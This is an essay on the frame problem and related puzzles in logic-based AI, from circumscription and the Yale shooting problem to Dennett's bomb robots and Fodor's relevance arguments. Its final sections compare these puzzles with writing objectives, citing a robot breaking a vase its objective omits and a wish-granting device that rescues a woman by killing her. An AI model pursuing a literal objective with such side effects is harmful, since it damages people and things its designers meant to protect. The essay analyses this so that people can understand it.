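People deal with the words "unless something prevents it" by assuming that nothing does, and they drop the assumption when they hear about the potato. A machine that only deduces can't do this. A proof stays valid when someone adds a premise, because the premises it rests on are all still there. New premises can therefore add conclusions but never remove any, a property logicians call monotonicity.

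Suppose the machine has proved that the car will start, and someone then tells it that there is a potato in the tailpipe and that no car starts with a blocked tailpipe. The machine can now prove that the car won't start, but it can still prove that the car will. Ordinary logic can handle a rule with a fixed list of exceptions, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it can't express a rule whose exceptions are open-ended, such as the law of inertia.

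In non-monotonic reasoning, a new premise can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of someone who typically meets an adviser on Thursday afternoons and so expects a meeting next Thursday. Nothing proves that next Thursday will be typical, but nothing suggests otherwise. If the person learns that the adviser will be away all week, they drop the expectation, though it is still true that the two typically meet on Thursdays.

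### Assuming that as little as possible is abnormal

Circumscription, McCarthy's method, keeps the ordinary rules of deduction and adds a premise. Roughly, the premise is that the only things with a certain property are those that must have it, given the facts. In a draft called *AI Applications of Circumscription* (1983), McCarthy found that many uses of the method needed only one predicate, ab, which stands for "abnormal". Here is the rowboat in that style:

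boat(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → can-cross(x)

leaks(x) → ab(x)

lacks-oars(x) → ab(x)

A model of these sentences is a way the world could be that makes all of them true. If the machine knows only that there is a boat, the boat leaks in some models, lacks oars in others, and in others is abnormal for a reason the sentences don't mention, such as a sea monster. In still others, nothing is wrong. Circumscription keeps only the minimal models, those in which no abnormal thing could be made normal without making one of the sentences false. The boat is normal in every minimal model, so the machine concludes that the boat can be used to cross. If someone adds that the boat leaks, the boat is abnormal in every remaining model, and the machine withdraws its conclusion.

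McCarthy wrote the preference for minimal models as a formula. To apply it to the boat, let A(ab) stand for the two sentences that list obstacles, the ones about leaks and oars, and let Φ be any predicate one might put in place of ab:

A(Φ) ∧ (for every x, Φ(x) → ab(x)) → (for every x, ab(x) → Φ(x))

In words, if those two sentences would still be true with Φ in place of ab, and Φ covers only things that are abnormal, then nothing else is abnormal. Let Φ(x) mean "x leaks or lacks oars". It follows that a boat is abnormal only if it leaks or lacks oars, which rules out the sea monster but not the leak. In the 1980 version, the machine had to know that there was no leak or make a further conjecture that there was none. The later version lets the other predicates vary while the machine minimises ab, so one step is enough.

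McCarthy didn't claim the result was certain. By convention, nothing matters in a puzzle except what it mentions or common sense implies. But someone who met the six travellers at a real river should treat the boat's soundness as a hypothesis, because they may not have taken all the relevant facts into account.

The same predicate gives a short law of inertia. Let holds(f, s) mean that fluent f is true in situation s, and let ab(f, a, s) mean that something about doing action a in s makes f stop being true:

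holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, a, s) → holds(f, result(a, s))

In 1986, McCarthy proposed treating the frame problem with this sentence and circumscription, which together should remove the need to write the 960 frame axioms for the household robot. Hanks and McDermott had meanwhile tested the approach on an example with a single gun.

### A gun that unloads itself

In the Yale shooting problem, a man is alive, someone loads a gun, everyone waits for a while, and someone then shoots him. (Later tellings call him Fred.) Hanks and McDermott used four axioms. One is the law of inertia above. The others are:

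- Fred is alive in the starting situation, s0.
- After loading, the gun is loaded.
- If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, Fred is dead afterwards, and the shooting is abnormal with respect to his being alive.

Call the situations after loading, waiting and shooting s1, s2 and s3. No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so we expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die. Some model does turn out that way, but so does another:

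| Situation | Expected model | Unexpected model |
|---|---|---|
| s0, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| s1, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| s2, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| s3, after shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Only abnormality | the shot ends Fred's life | the wait unloads the gun |

Both models are minimal, because every model must contain at least one abnormality and each model in the table contains exactly one. If the gun is loaded in s2, the shot must be abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive. If it isn't, the gun has stopped being loaded since s1, so the wait must be abnormal.

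Counting abnormalities doesn't help to choose between the two models, since each has one. If the shot also broke a window and woke a neighbour, the expected model would have three abnormalities and the unexpected one still only one, so choosing the model with the fewest abnormalities would lead to the conclusion that the gun unloaded itself. Circumscription rejects a model only if another model's abnormalities form a proper subset of its own, and here neither set contains the other.

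A machine that accepts only what is true in all minimal models can conclude that Fred is alive after the wait, but not whether he is alive after the shot. Such caution is sometimes right. Hanks and McDermott mention Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, the machine should draw no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist. But whoever wrote the axioms about Fred expected the gun to stay loaded during the wait.

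Alternatively, the machine can choose one acceptable set of conclusions and reason within it until new information forces a change. Raymond Reiter, who developed a rival method called default logic, saw default reasoning this way. The machine might then choose the model in which Fred survives. The law of inertia is one short sentence that was meant to save people from writing a long list, but it permits this conclusion, which nobody intended and the list would have excluded.

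Hanks and McDermott obtained the same two outcomes in default logic and in a third system, which McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle, so the fault wasn't specific to circumscription. They were also surprised that a single default could conflict with itself. If the machine starts from s0 and assumes at each step that nothing abnormal happens, it infers that the gun stays loaded and then has to accept that the shot is abnormal. If it starts from s3 and works backwards, it first assumes that Fred survives normally, infers that the gun wasn't loaded, and then has to accept that the wait was abnormal.

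### Putting time and causes back

The obvious repair is to make the machine reason forwards in time. Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the one where Fred dies. Vladimir Lifschitz modified circumscription to express a similar preference. Hanks and McDermott accepted that such repairs work on the example, but complained that they give up circumscription's appeal as a simple extension of logic that didn't depend on the problem. If someone must first work out which conclusions are right and then choose an ordering of models that yields them, the ordering is the real theory of reasoning, and the logic adds little.

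This criticism is strong because the ordering can also be wrong. Logicians often illustrate this with a car that is parked in the evening and gone in the morning. If abnormalities happen as late as possible, the thief took the car moments before the owner came back, but the owner has no reason to think so. Hanks and McDermott themselves noticed a related limit, that after a wait of several years it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986), McCarthy considered night, which persists only until dawn. His intuition was that one should include such definite knowledge in the default itself instead of treating every dawn as an exception.

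Another repair changes how effects are written. The axiom about shooting is an implication, and ordinary logic also allows reasoning backward from it. From "if the gun was loaded, Fred is dead" and "Fred is alive", it follows that the gun wasn't loaded. The machine reached the unexpected model through this backward step, but causation runs only from the loaded gun to Fred's death.

Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, already included a "frame default" in his survey of default reasoning. In its later form, the rule lets one conclude that a fluent that held before an action still holds afterward, if this can be consistently assumed. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts that the idea went untested for years and then suffered from the reaction to the Yale example, even though Hanks and McDermott hadn't used the frame default but had translated McCarthy's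 abnormality predicate into default logic.

The frame default recovered through logic programming, where programmers write rules that work in one direction only. For the shooting, slightly simplified, they might write:

loaded(s2) ← loaded(s1), unless the program derives ¬loaded(s2)

dead(s3) ← loaded(s2)

The program can derive what is on the left of an arrow from what is on the right, but not the reverse. No rule yields ¬loaded(s2), so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. The program can't infer that the gun is empty from Fred's survival, because that would mean applying the second rule backwards. This repair is better than ordering abnormalities by date because it doesn't require every exception to be late, but it does require the person writing the rules to know the direction of causation.

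### One axiom for each fluent

Other researchers avoided minimal models. Schubert describes a room in which the only possible agents are a man, a robot and a cat. The man walks across the room and the robot carries the cat in a box. To show that the cat hasn't changed colour, we list everything that could change it, such as painting or dyeing, and observe that nobody did any of these things. The proof needs no axiom about walking and colours. Schubert also thought that the usual default, that things change only when we can prove they do, was false in worlds we know incompletely. He limited his method to worlds with fully specified actions.

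Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, turned this approach into a general recipe. A fluent holds after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was already true and the action didn't make it false. In symbols, with ∨ for "or" and ↔ for "exactly when":

F(result(a, s)) ↔ made-true(F, a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬made-false(F, a, s))

This is called a successor state axiom because it determines what is true in the situation that follows an action. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, derive one for whether an object is broken. They begin with three effect axioms: dropping a fragile object breaks it, an exploding bomb breaks whatever is next to it, and repairing an object makes it unbroken. They then assume that these are the only ways an object can become broken or unbroken. So if an object was intact and is now broken, either someone dropped it and it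 was fragile, or a bomb went off beside it.

That sentence can be rearranged into a single frame axiom that covers every action. If an object was intact, and nobody dropped it while it was fragile or set off a bomb beside it, it is still intact. Combining this with the effect axioms shows that an object is broken after an action exactly when the action was dropping it while it was fragile, the action was setting off a bomb beside it, or it was already broken and the action wasn't repairing it.

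Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, compares the number of axioms in Reiter's method with the number needed when frame axioms are written by hand. With F fluents and A actions, Reiter's method needs F + A axioms: one successor state axiom for each fluent and one axiom for each action stating when it is possible. Writing frame axioms by hand could take about 2 × F × A, because for each action, a fluent may need one axiom for staying true and another for staying false. The household robot has 50 fluents and 20 actions, so it needs 70 axioms instead of as many as 2,000.

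The figure of 70 leaves out the axioms that distinguish actions from one another. With 20 actions there are 190 pairs to distinguish, and 20 more axioms must say that two occurrences of the same action are identical only if they involve the same objects. The total is then 280, still a large reduction. Brachman and Levesque point out that each of Reiter's axioms grows only with the number of actions that affect its fluent. Most actions don't affect most fluents, so the axioms don't just repeat the old list in longer sentences.

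The shooting now needs only two successor state axioms:

loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)

alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

Waiting does not load the gun, but the gun was loaded before the wait, so it is still loaded afterwards. Fred is alive until the shot and dead after it. The machine deduces all this in ordinary logic, and there is no second model to exclude.

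Reiter's method depends on the assumption that the list of causes is complete. In *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, Schubert calls the method an elegant and useful extension of the earlier approach, and says it covers cases where the known effect axioms describe every way a change can happen. If the list isn't complete, the method has the same weakness as the STRIPS assumption. The axiom for being broken doesn't include pushing a box through a vase, so the machine can prove that the vase is intact after the push.

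Reiter therefore kept the default assumption that nothing unlisted happens, but a person makes it before the machine starts, whereas McCarthy's machine makes it while reasoning. Reiter's finished axiom no longer looks like a guess. If people later discover another cause of breakage, a sentence about it would contradict the old axiom, so they have to add the cause to the list of effects and generate the axiom again. This is a minor chore for an engineer with a program to do it, but a bigger concession for the advice taker, which was supposed to learn from one more sentence.

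### The spoon in the cup

A complete list of causes is especially hard to write when actions have indirect effects, a difficulty called the ramification problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot moves a cup from a cupboard to a table while a spoon is resting in the cup. Suppose the only axiom about moving things is that a moved object ends up where someone moves it. If that list of causes is complete, the spoon stays in the cupboard. It also stays in the cup, since nobody took it out. Once someone adds the axiom that whatever is in a cup is where the cup is, the machine can derive a contradiction, because the spoon is then both in the cupboard and on the table.

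One could write the indirect effect into the axiom for position, so that an object moves if someone moves it or moves something that contains it. This works well for the spoon. But the person writing the axioms has to trace every such consequence in advance, and Soutchanski calls it a strong assumption that they have done so. The task is manageable when the dependencies run in one direction, as they do here, where the cup carries the spoon but not the reverse. If two blocks are glued together, either can carry the other, so the dependencies are circular.

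Minimising change runs into the Yale problem again. When the cup moves from the cupboard to the table, the spoon inside may move with it, or it may stay in the cupboard and no longer be in the cup. Each outcome requires one extra change, so a machine looking for as few changes as possible can't choose between them. As with the gun, the direction of causation decides the outcome. A one-way rule that the cup's position determines the position of its contents allows only the ordinary outcome, in which the spoon moves with the cup.

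Lifschitz reports that this idea was used in the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether astronauts could still manoeuvre the Space Shuttle if several parts of its Reaction Control System had failed. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and the other effects follow through wires and valves. The developers described the direct effect, wrote separate rules for the device, and used the frame default for whatever didn't change. Successor state axioms would have been harder to apply, because nobody had a simple way to extend explanation closure to such indirect effects.

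### Assume success and explain failure

Reiter's recipe does much less for the qualification problem. It gives each action an axiom that states exactly when the action is possible. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object isn't too heavy, and the robot is next to it. This implies that the robot can pick up an object that meets these conditions even if it is glued down. Soutchanski acknowledges that the policy ignores all the "minor" qualifications. Many planning programs do the same, and it often works, but it amounts to declaring the rule true despite the qualifications it leaves out.

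Later researchers let the machine assume that an action would succeed, but also let it withdraw that assumption. The simplest method is to treat every obstacle as abnormal and minimise the abnormalities. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* addresses a flaw in this method that closely resembles the Yale example. Suppose someone tries to put a potato in a car's tailpipe and then turns the key. The first action can fail if, say, the potato is too heavy to lift, and the second fails if the tailpipe is blocked. In one minimal model, the potato goes in and the car won't start. In another, the potato is too heavy, so the tailpipe stays clear and the car starts. Each model has one obstacle, so minimisation can't choose between them, even though only the first is a reasonable prediction.

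Thielscher treats obstacles as effects that need causes. The machine assumes at the start that nothing prevents an action, and an obstacle appears later only if something causes it. Putting a potato in the tailpipe causes a blocked exhaust. Nothing has made the potato too heavy to lift, so the machine doesn't consider the possibility that the potato stayed out of the tailpipe and the car will start. If the car fails to start when no obstacle has been reported, the machine drops its assumption that there was none and looks for an explanation among the known obstacles. It can keep its other beliefs, which the contradiction would make useless in classical logic.

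In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg proposed that whether a situation is abnormal shouldn't depend on how it came about. They applied the idea to the shooting and to a world of blocks in which moves can fail. The philosopher John Pollock went further, claiming to have solved the frame, qualification and ramification problems together, and implemented the reasoning in a program called OSCAR.

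These methods solve the problem of how to act on incomplete preconditions. The driver no longer has to prove that the tailpipe is clear before turning the key, and a machine can recover when the engine doesn't start. But defaults don't help the machine identify obstacles missing from its knowledge. If it has no concept of glue, it will predict that a glued block will move with the same confidence as for any other block. After the failure, it can conclude that something went wrong, but it can't identify glue as the reason unless someone gives it the concept.

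### What "more-or-less solved" covers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", citing Lifschitz's account. Earlier, McDermott (1987), until then an enthusiastic advocate of writing common sense in logic, had reported "with special pain" that his conclusions about progress were mostly negative. Both judgements are defensible because they concern different questions. McDermott was asking whether people could capture common sense in logic. The later verdict covers only whether, once someone has described what actions change, a logic can infer what they leave unchanged without a huge list of axioms. The evidence on that narrower question is good, since there are several working methods and one of them helped to operate a spacecraft.

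The qualifier "more-or-less" is still needed because Reiter's solution has limits. He called it simple "(sometimes)" in the title of his paper. Soutchanski explains that it covers actions that happen one at a time, have definite outcomes and whose duration is ignored. It doesn't cover a coin toss that may land either way, or pushing a box continuously across a room. Researchers have extended the methods to many such cases, but no single convenient package includes all the extensions.

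Applying the axioms also takes computation. Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999) distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential one. To compute the full state of a world with 50 fluents after each of 1,000 actions, a machine may have to apply a successor state axiom 50,000 times, mostly to establish that a fluent has not changed. Thielscher's alternative describes how an action updates the whole state, by removing what became false and adding what became true. This is close to what STRIPS did in 1971, but it adds a proper logical account of why the remaining facts can be kept.

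None of these solutions finds the fluents, actions or causes that a description has left out. People supply them, and the logic derives the consequences. McCarthy noted that the results of circumscription also depend on which predicates one uses to state the facts, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor later attacked the law of inertia on similar grounds. Engineers had drawings of every valve in the Space Shuttle's thrusters and could settle the vocabulary before the program ran, but nobody has such drawings for a kitchen.

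## Is there a deeper problem of knowing what is relevant?

Even if a robot stored a full description of a kitchen, with every object, action and cause, it would still have to find the few facts relevant to its next action in the seconds before it acted. Philosophers mostly called this relevance problem the frame problem, which started a dispute over whether it had anything to do with the problem McCarthy and Hayes had given that name.

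### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known account is a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot named R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew that, but it hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out with the battery.

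Its designers build a new robot, R1D1, which deduces the consequences of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after it starts to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels. So the designers build R2D1, which labels consequences as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room until the bomb goes off again. When the designers yell at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of consequences and adding each one to a list.

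R1 matters most for a comparison with objectives because its goal was right. It had to look after itself, and it needed the battery for that. It also had enough knowledge. It knew where the bomb was, and it must have known that things on a wagon move with the wagon, since its plan for the battery relied on this. But it never applied that rule to the bomb. A robot may break a vase because its description of the world is false or because its objective omits the vase, but R1 failed without either fault. The designers call the bomb's movement a side effect, but R1's objective did cover the harm, since losing the battery defeats the robot's own goal.

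Everything R1D1 proves is true, but it could go on proving things forever. Dennett imagines that it also knows exactly how likely each effect is. It believes that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. Only the last belief matters, but the probabilities don't show which one does. Dennett concludes that this difficulty is different from the problem of induction, which concerns what one should expect given one's evidence. R1D1 could have perfect expectations and still not find the one it needs in time.

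R2D1 fails because it has to derive consequences before it can label them relevant or irrelevant, so labelling them doesn't reduce its work. Dennett quotes a related complaint from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that each new axiom in a logical system permits more conclusions, so axioms about relevance would leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Non-monotonic reasoning addresses only part of this complaint, because it withdraws conclusions that may be false. R1D1's conclusion about the walls was correct, and the robot needed a way to avoid starting that proof at all.

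### A dispute about the name

Dennett apologised to McCarthy and Hayes for taking over their term. McCarthy responded in an unpublished file of notes, *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985). He wanted to keep "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he thought non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved, and he liked McDermott's name for the wider one, the "prediction problem". Jerry Fodor's version was wider still. Hayes said that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas", according to Sperber and Wilson's *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996).

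The two sides were addressing different problems. Dietrich and Fields (1995), in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, separate the designer's view of the frame problem from the robot's. The designer has to find a compact way to write down what actions do, which is the problem McCarthy and Hayes set. Dennett and Fodor mostly discussed the robot's problem, which is to decide, in the middle of a task, which of its beliefs to reconsider.

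McCarthy and Hayes were right about the terminology, because a robot could use Reiter's compact axioms and still spend its last minute proving irrelevant facts about wall colours. But Dennett used one name for both problems because a solution to the narrow one might only move the difficulty elsewhere. His example is the STRIPS assumption that an action changes only what its description mentions. If someone carries a plate with a turkey on it to the table, and the description mentions only the plate, the machine's model still places the turkey in the kitchen.

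That example is less damaging than it looks. A rule that things on a plate move with the plate covers the turkey, just as a similar rule covered the spoon in the cup. R1 could have applied its rule about wagons to everything on the wagon in almost no time. But no such repair gives a robot a general way to tell which of its many rules it should apply before it acts.

### Can botany matter to astronomy?

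Fodor argued that we can't fix in advance what is relevant to deciding what to believe. He contrasted this with perception. Two lines of equal length can look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system evidently doesn't use everything the person knows. A process restricted in this way has little to search through. But when we decide what to believe, Fodor thought, any belief may turn out to bear on any other. He took science as his model and wrote that "our botany constrains our astronomy".

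Dietrich and Fields give the example of Mendel's work on heredity. When biologists rediscovered it in the early twentieth century, they took it for an alternative to Darwin's theory, and its relevance to evolution became obvious only later. Everyday facts can also be relevant in ways that aren't obvious. The date, for example, matters to how a robot should carry a cup of tea if today is the day someone polishes the floor.

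If anything may be relevant, any fixed limit on what to consider may leave out something that matters, but examining everything would take too long. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Yet people revise their beliefs quickly and fairly well, so he concluded that they do something nobody knows how to make a computer do.

The point about boundaries seems correct if the question is whether a boundary can come with a guarantee. The claim about people is much weaker. Sperber and Wilson describe a cook choosing a dinner for Granny. She likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant that specialises in osso bucco, so the cook makes osso bucco, forgetting that she once said you can't find good veal any more. The decision was reasonable, though it ignored relevant evidence the cook had in memory. Sperber and Wilson think people always decide using only some of the relevant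 evidence.

In *So how does the mind work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly objects that Fodor's standard comes from what the scientific community has achieved over thousands of years, and that individual common sense does nothing comparable. Dietrich and Fields go further and argue that no physical system, computers included, could meet the standard. They reach this conclusion by interpreting Fodor as requiring a search through every fact in the universe, which is harsh, because he wrote only of a nonarbitrary sample of the available and relevant evidence. But even the milder standard doesn't give a robot a way to choose the sample.

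### Fridgeons

Fodor's other argument is about the law of inertia, which is a sensible default only if most things stay the same when someone acts. Whether they do depends on which things one counts. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when his fridge is on, so every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon when he switches the fridge on and stops being one when he switches it off.

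Whether an action leaves most fluents unchanged depends on which fluents are counted. Suppose a household robot tracks 50 fluents, one of which is whether the fridge is on. Pressing the fridge's switch changes one of the 50. If we add a fluent for each of 1,000 particles to record whether it is a fridgeon, which every particle is whenever the fridge is on, pressing the switch changes 1,001 of 1,050 fluents, although adding them changed nothing in the kitchen.

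Logic can handle fridgeons easily, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. One definition covers all of them:

fridgeon(x, s) ↔ particle(x) ∧ on(fridge, s)

Mistakes arise only if a programmer omits the definition and treats each particle's fridgeon status as an independent fluent. The robot then applies the law of inertia 1,000 times and is wrong every time. Fodor asked what entitles anyone to leave fridgeons out of the vocabulary. His question resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour "grue", which applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

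Sperber and Wilson reply that we can infer nothing further from learning that a particle is a fridgeon, whereas we can infer from learning that food is refrigerated that it will keep longer and taste different. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, adds that the point doesn't depend on strange concepts. The location of an elementary particle is a legitimate property that changes even more often than Fodor's fridge goes on and off, and people ignore it because it is irrelevant to almost anything they do. On this view, deciding which concepts to use is itself a problem of deciding what is relevant.

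These replies explain why people ignore fridgeons. They don't give programmers a rule for choosing fluents, but programmers aren't tempted to include fridgeons anyway. They are more likely to leave out something ordinary, such as whether the floor is slippery. Fodor's argument does show that the truth of "most things stay the same" depends on how we describe the world as well as on the world itself. This matters wherever people count changes, including when they choose the variables in an impact penalty.

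### A regress of contexts

An obvious answer to Fodor is that the task limits what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, it matters that the cup is ready to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could therefore list what is relevant in each context. Minsky and Roger Schank proposed something like this, in which stored descriptions of typical situations direct the machine's attention to what usually matters in them.

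Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, asked how the machine would recognise which context it was in. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example of a program looking at a picture. To pick out two dots as eyes, the program must already have recognised a face. To recognise a face, it must pick out features such as hair from among the shadows, and those features count as relevant only in a broader context, such as a domestic scene, where one expects faces. The program must also recognise that scene as social rather than meteorological, or it might attend to the clouds instead of the people. Recognising each context requires first recognising a broader one, so the program can never start.

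Wheeler raises the same difficulty for rules of thumb. If a machine uses them to select relevant facts, it needs something to select the relevant rules of thumb, and then something to select that. He also reports a point by Horgan and Tienson that compounds the difficulty. The machine is supposed to retrieve only the relevant facts, but it can't judge whether a stored fact is relevant until it has retrieved it.

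The regress arises only if the machine must choose each rule by consulting another rule. McCarthy's notes on Dennett discuss a different regress, and his answer to it applies here too. In a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise, the tortoise keeps demanding a justification for *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". McCarthy thought Achilles should have said that he could go on justifying the rule, but that he uses it because of how he is built. In the same way, a program could react to two dots above a line without first establishing that it is looking at a face. This would end the regress, but it wouldn't guarantee the right reaction, since the program would sometimes react to an electrical socket as if it were a face.

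Dreyfus didn't think people were caught in the regress either. According to Gryz, he regarded the frame problem as a pseudo-problem that comes from mistaking thinking for the manipulation of stored facts. In his view, skilled people respond to situations directly, with bodies and habits that already fit those situations. Wheeler is sympathetic but objects that this account is incomplete until someone explains how a physical system could have such skills. The objection seems right, since "people just respond to what matters" describes the ability that everyone in this debate was trying to explain.

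### Sleeping dogs

Most programmers went on building systems without settling any of this. McDermott called their method the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. Like STRIPS, such a program updates its records of whatever an action affected and doesn't examine the rest. After moving a cup, it doesn't check whether a spoon was inside unless its task involves spoons, so its record of the spoon's location may be wrong.

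McDermott thought critics made too much of such errors, because people also miss consequences they have all the information to work out. Beginners at chess do this constantly. Dennett agrees that people make such errors, and gives the example of people who plan how to move a piano, sometimes walking the route beforehand, and then run into an obstacle they could have foreseen. He suggests that people rarely paint themselves into corners because they remember stories about fools who did, and because they check their progress as they go, much as the robot Shakey's monitor did.

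This fits the theory of bounded rationality, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon and holds that a reasoner with limited time and memory should look for a good enough answer rather than the best one. In a more detailed proposal, Sperber and Wilson measure the relevance of a piece of information by how much it changes one's beliefs, set against the effort of processing it. On their account, the mind starts with whatever is easiest to notice or remember. It continues while the results justify the effort, and drops a line of thought when a competing one seems likely to produce more. It doesn't have to calculate these quantities, because a rough sense of whether they are rising or falling would be enough. Sperber and Wilson concede that such a mind would pursue some useless thoughts for too long and abandon some excellent ones too early.

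Fodor replies that something still has to determine where the cut-off goes. R1 was itself a bounded reasoner, and it stopped thinking too early. If a robot may examine 100 consequences before it acts, someone or something has to determine which 100. Wheeler argues that if the limit is the same in every situation, there is no reason to expect it to exclude only irrelevant consequences. If the limit varies with the situation, the robot has to recognise the situation first. Fast searching doesn't help with this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, a search engine can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone has decided to look up those two words.

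So an appeal to human limits explains why a robot needn't be perfect, but not how it could be as good as a person. But the rejoinder doesn't show that good cut-offs are impossible or mysterious. Sperber and Wilson point out that people notice moving objects more than still ones, and sudden noises more than constant ones. Evolution could have produced these habits by trial and error, without anyone defining relevance. They should work well in familiar surroundings and worse in strange ones, which is roughly how people perform.

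### What remains without sentences

Several of these difficulties come from storing knowledge as sentences and reasoning with explicit rules. A machine that doesn't deduce theorems won't get stuck deducing that the walls keep their colour. Not every reasoner has to go through a complete list of its beliefs after each action, and Dietrich and Fields doubt that people even have one. Most people believe that there are no horses on the moon and that it is dark inside their livers, but they probably work these things out when someone asks. Dreyfus's regress is also a much weaker objection to a system that responds to its surroundings without choosing a rule, although whether neural networks reliably pick out what is relevant is a separate question.

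The choice of vocabulary is harder to avoid. Any system that treats its surroundings as unchanged has to distinguish some features and ignore others, whether or not it has words for them. If nothing in a robot responds to the difference between a wet floor and a dry one, the robot can't take that difference into account.

Limited time is a problem for every agent, even in a closed setting like chess, where the rules are fixed and everything relevant is visible on the board. If each player has about 30 legal moves at every turn, the next five moves by each side can go in 30¹⁰ ways, or about 590 trillion. A computer that examined 100 million of these a second would need 68 days. Some methods can safely skip many of the sequences, but no player can follow them all to the end of the game, however it represents the board. It may therefore lose because of a line it didn't examine.

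R1's mistake was of this kind, so a correct objective and true beliefs aren't enough to keep a machine from doing harm. With more time before the bomb went off, R1D1 could have deduced that the bomb was coming along. Extra time wouldn't help the robot in the living room, because its objective gives it no reason to go round the vase.

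## Does writing an objective raise the same difficulty as writing axioms?

A designer who deducts points when a robot breaks a vase may later have to add penalties for damaging the electrical socket and then the walls, each after the robot happens to break it. McCarthy and Hayes repaired their proof about the phone call in much the same way, by adding whatever the plan happened to need.

All three problems with axioms about action have counterparts in objectives:

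| Problem | In axioms about action | In an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Frame problem | Unlisted non-effects: opening a phone book doesn't move the telephone | Unlisted things to preserve: the vase should stay intact |
| Qualification problem | Unlisted preconditions: nothing blocks the tailpipe | Unlisted exceptions to the goal: don't move the box if the cat is asleep in it |
| Ramification problem | Indirect effects: moving the cup also moves the spoon | Side effects: opening the door lets in wind that knocks over the vase |

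Indirect effects and side effects overlap only partly. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens its front door to go to a store, after which the wind knocks over a vase in the house. The broken vase is an indirect effect of opening the door and a side effect of going to the store. A robot that walks into a vase breaks it directly, but this is still a side effect because the objective doesn't mention the vase. When someone moves a cup to get the spoon in it onto the table, the spoon's movement is an indirect effect but not a side effect, because the person wants it. A robot could therefore predict every indirect effect of its actions and still have no reason to avoid any of them.

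The comparison with the frame problem is also limited, because an objective may need far fewer entries than a set of frame axioms. Frame axioms pair actions with fluents, so the household robot could need nearly 1,000 of them. An objective scores outcomes, so one deduction for a broken vase covers every action that might break it. If each fluent mattered independently of the others, the objective would need only one entry for each of the robot's 50 fluents, rather than one for each pairing of action and fluent.

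But how much one fluent matters can depend on the others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Yet the vase might matter if it is sacred and the patients believe that knocking it over will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Fifty true-or-false fluents have 2⁵⁰ combinations (about 1.1 quadrillion), and in principle each could deserve its own score. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, but "don't break the vase" has exceptions, those exceptions have exceptions, and the designer may not have thought of a relevant fluent at all. The qualification problem has all these features, so it resembles the difficulty of writing objectives more closely than the frame problem in its narrow sense does.

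### A wish and its patches

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, imagines a device called the Outcome Pump. It makes a specified outcome much more probable by resetting time unless that outcome occurs. The device has no mind and doesn't understand English. Its user is in a wheelchair, and the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The user holds up a photo of her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and hurls her body into the air.

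Suppose the user rules out explosions by making a reset almost certain if the building's materials scatter too widely. The mother then falls out of a window and breaks her neck. A longer wish also rules out the walls crumbling and a rescue worker carrying out her body after the fire. Each added condition excludes one bad way of granting the wish but leaves others.

McCarthy's inventive dunce also had an answer to every correction. The bridge half a mile upstream is the closer match for the explosion, because it reaches the goal in a way that whoever posed the puzzle never meant to allow. The leaking boat isn't a good match, because a leak stops the plan from working.

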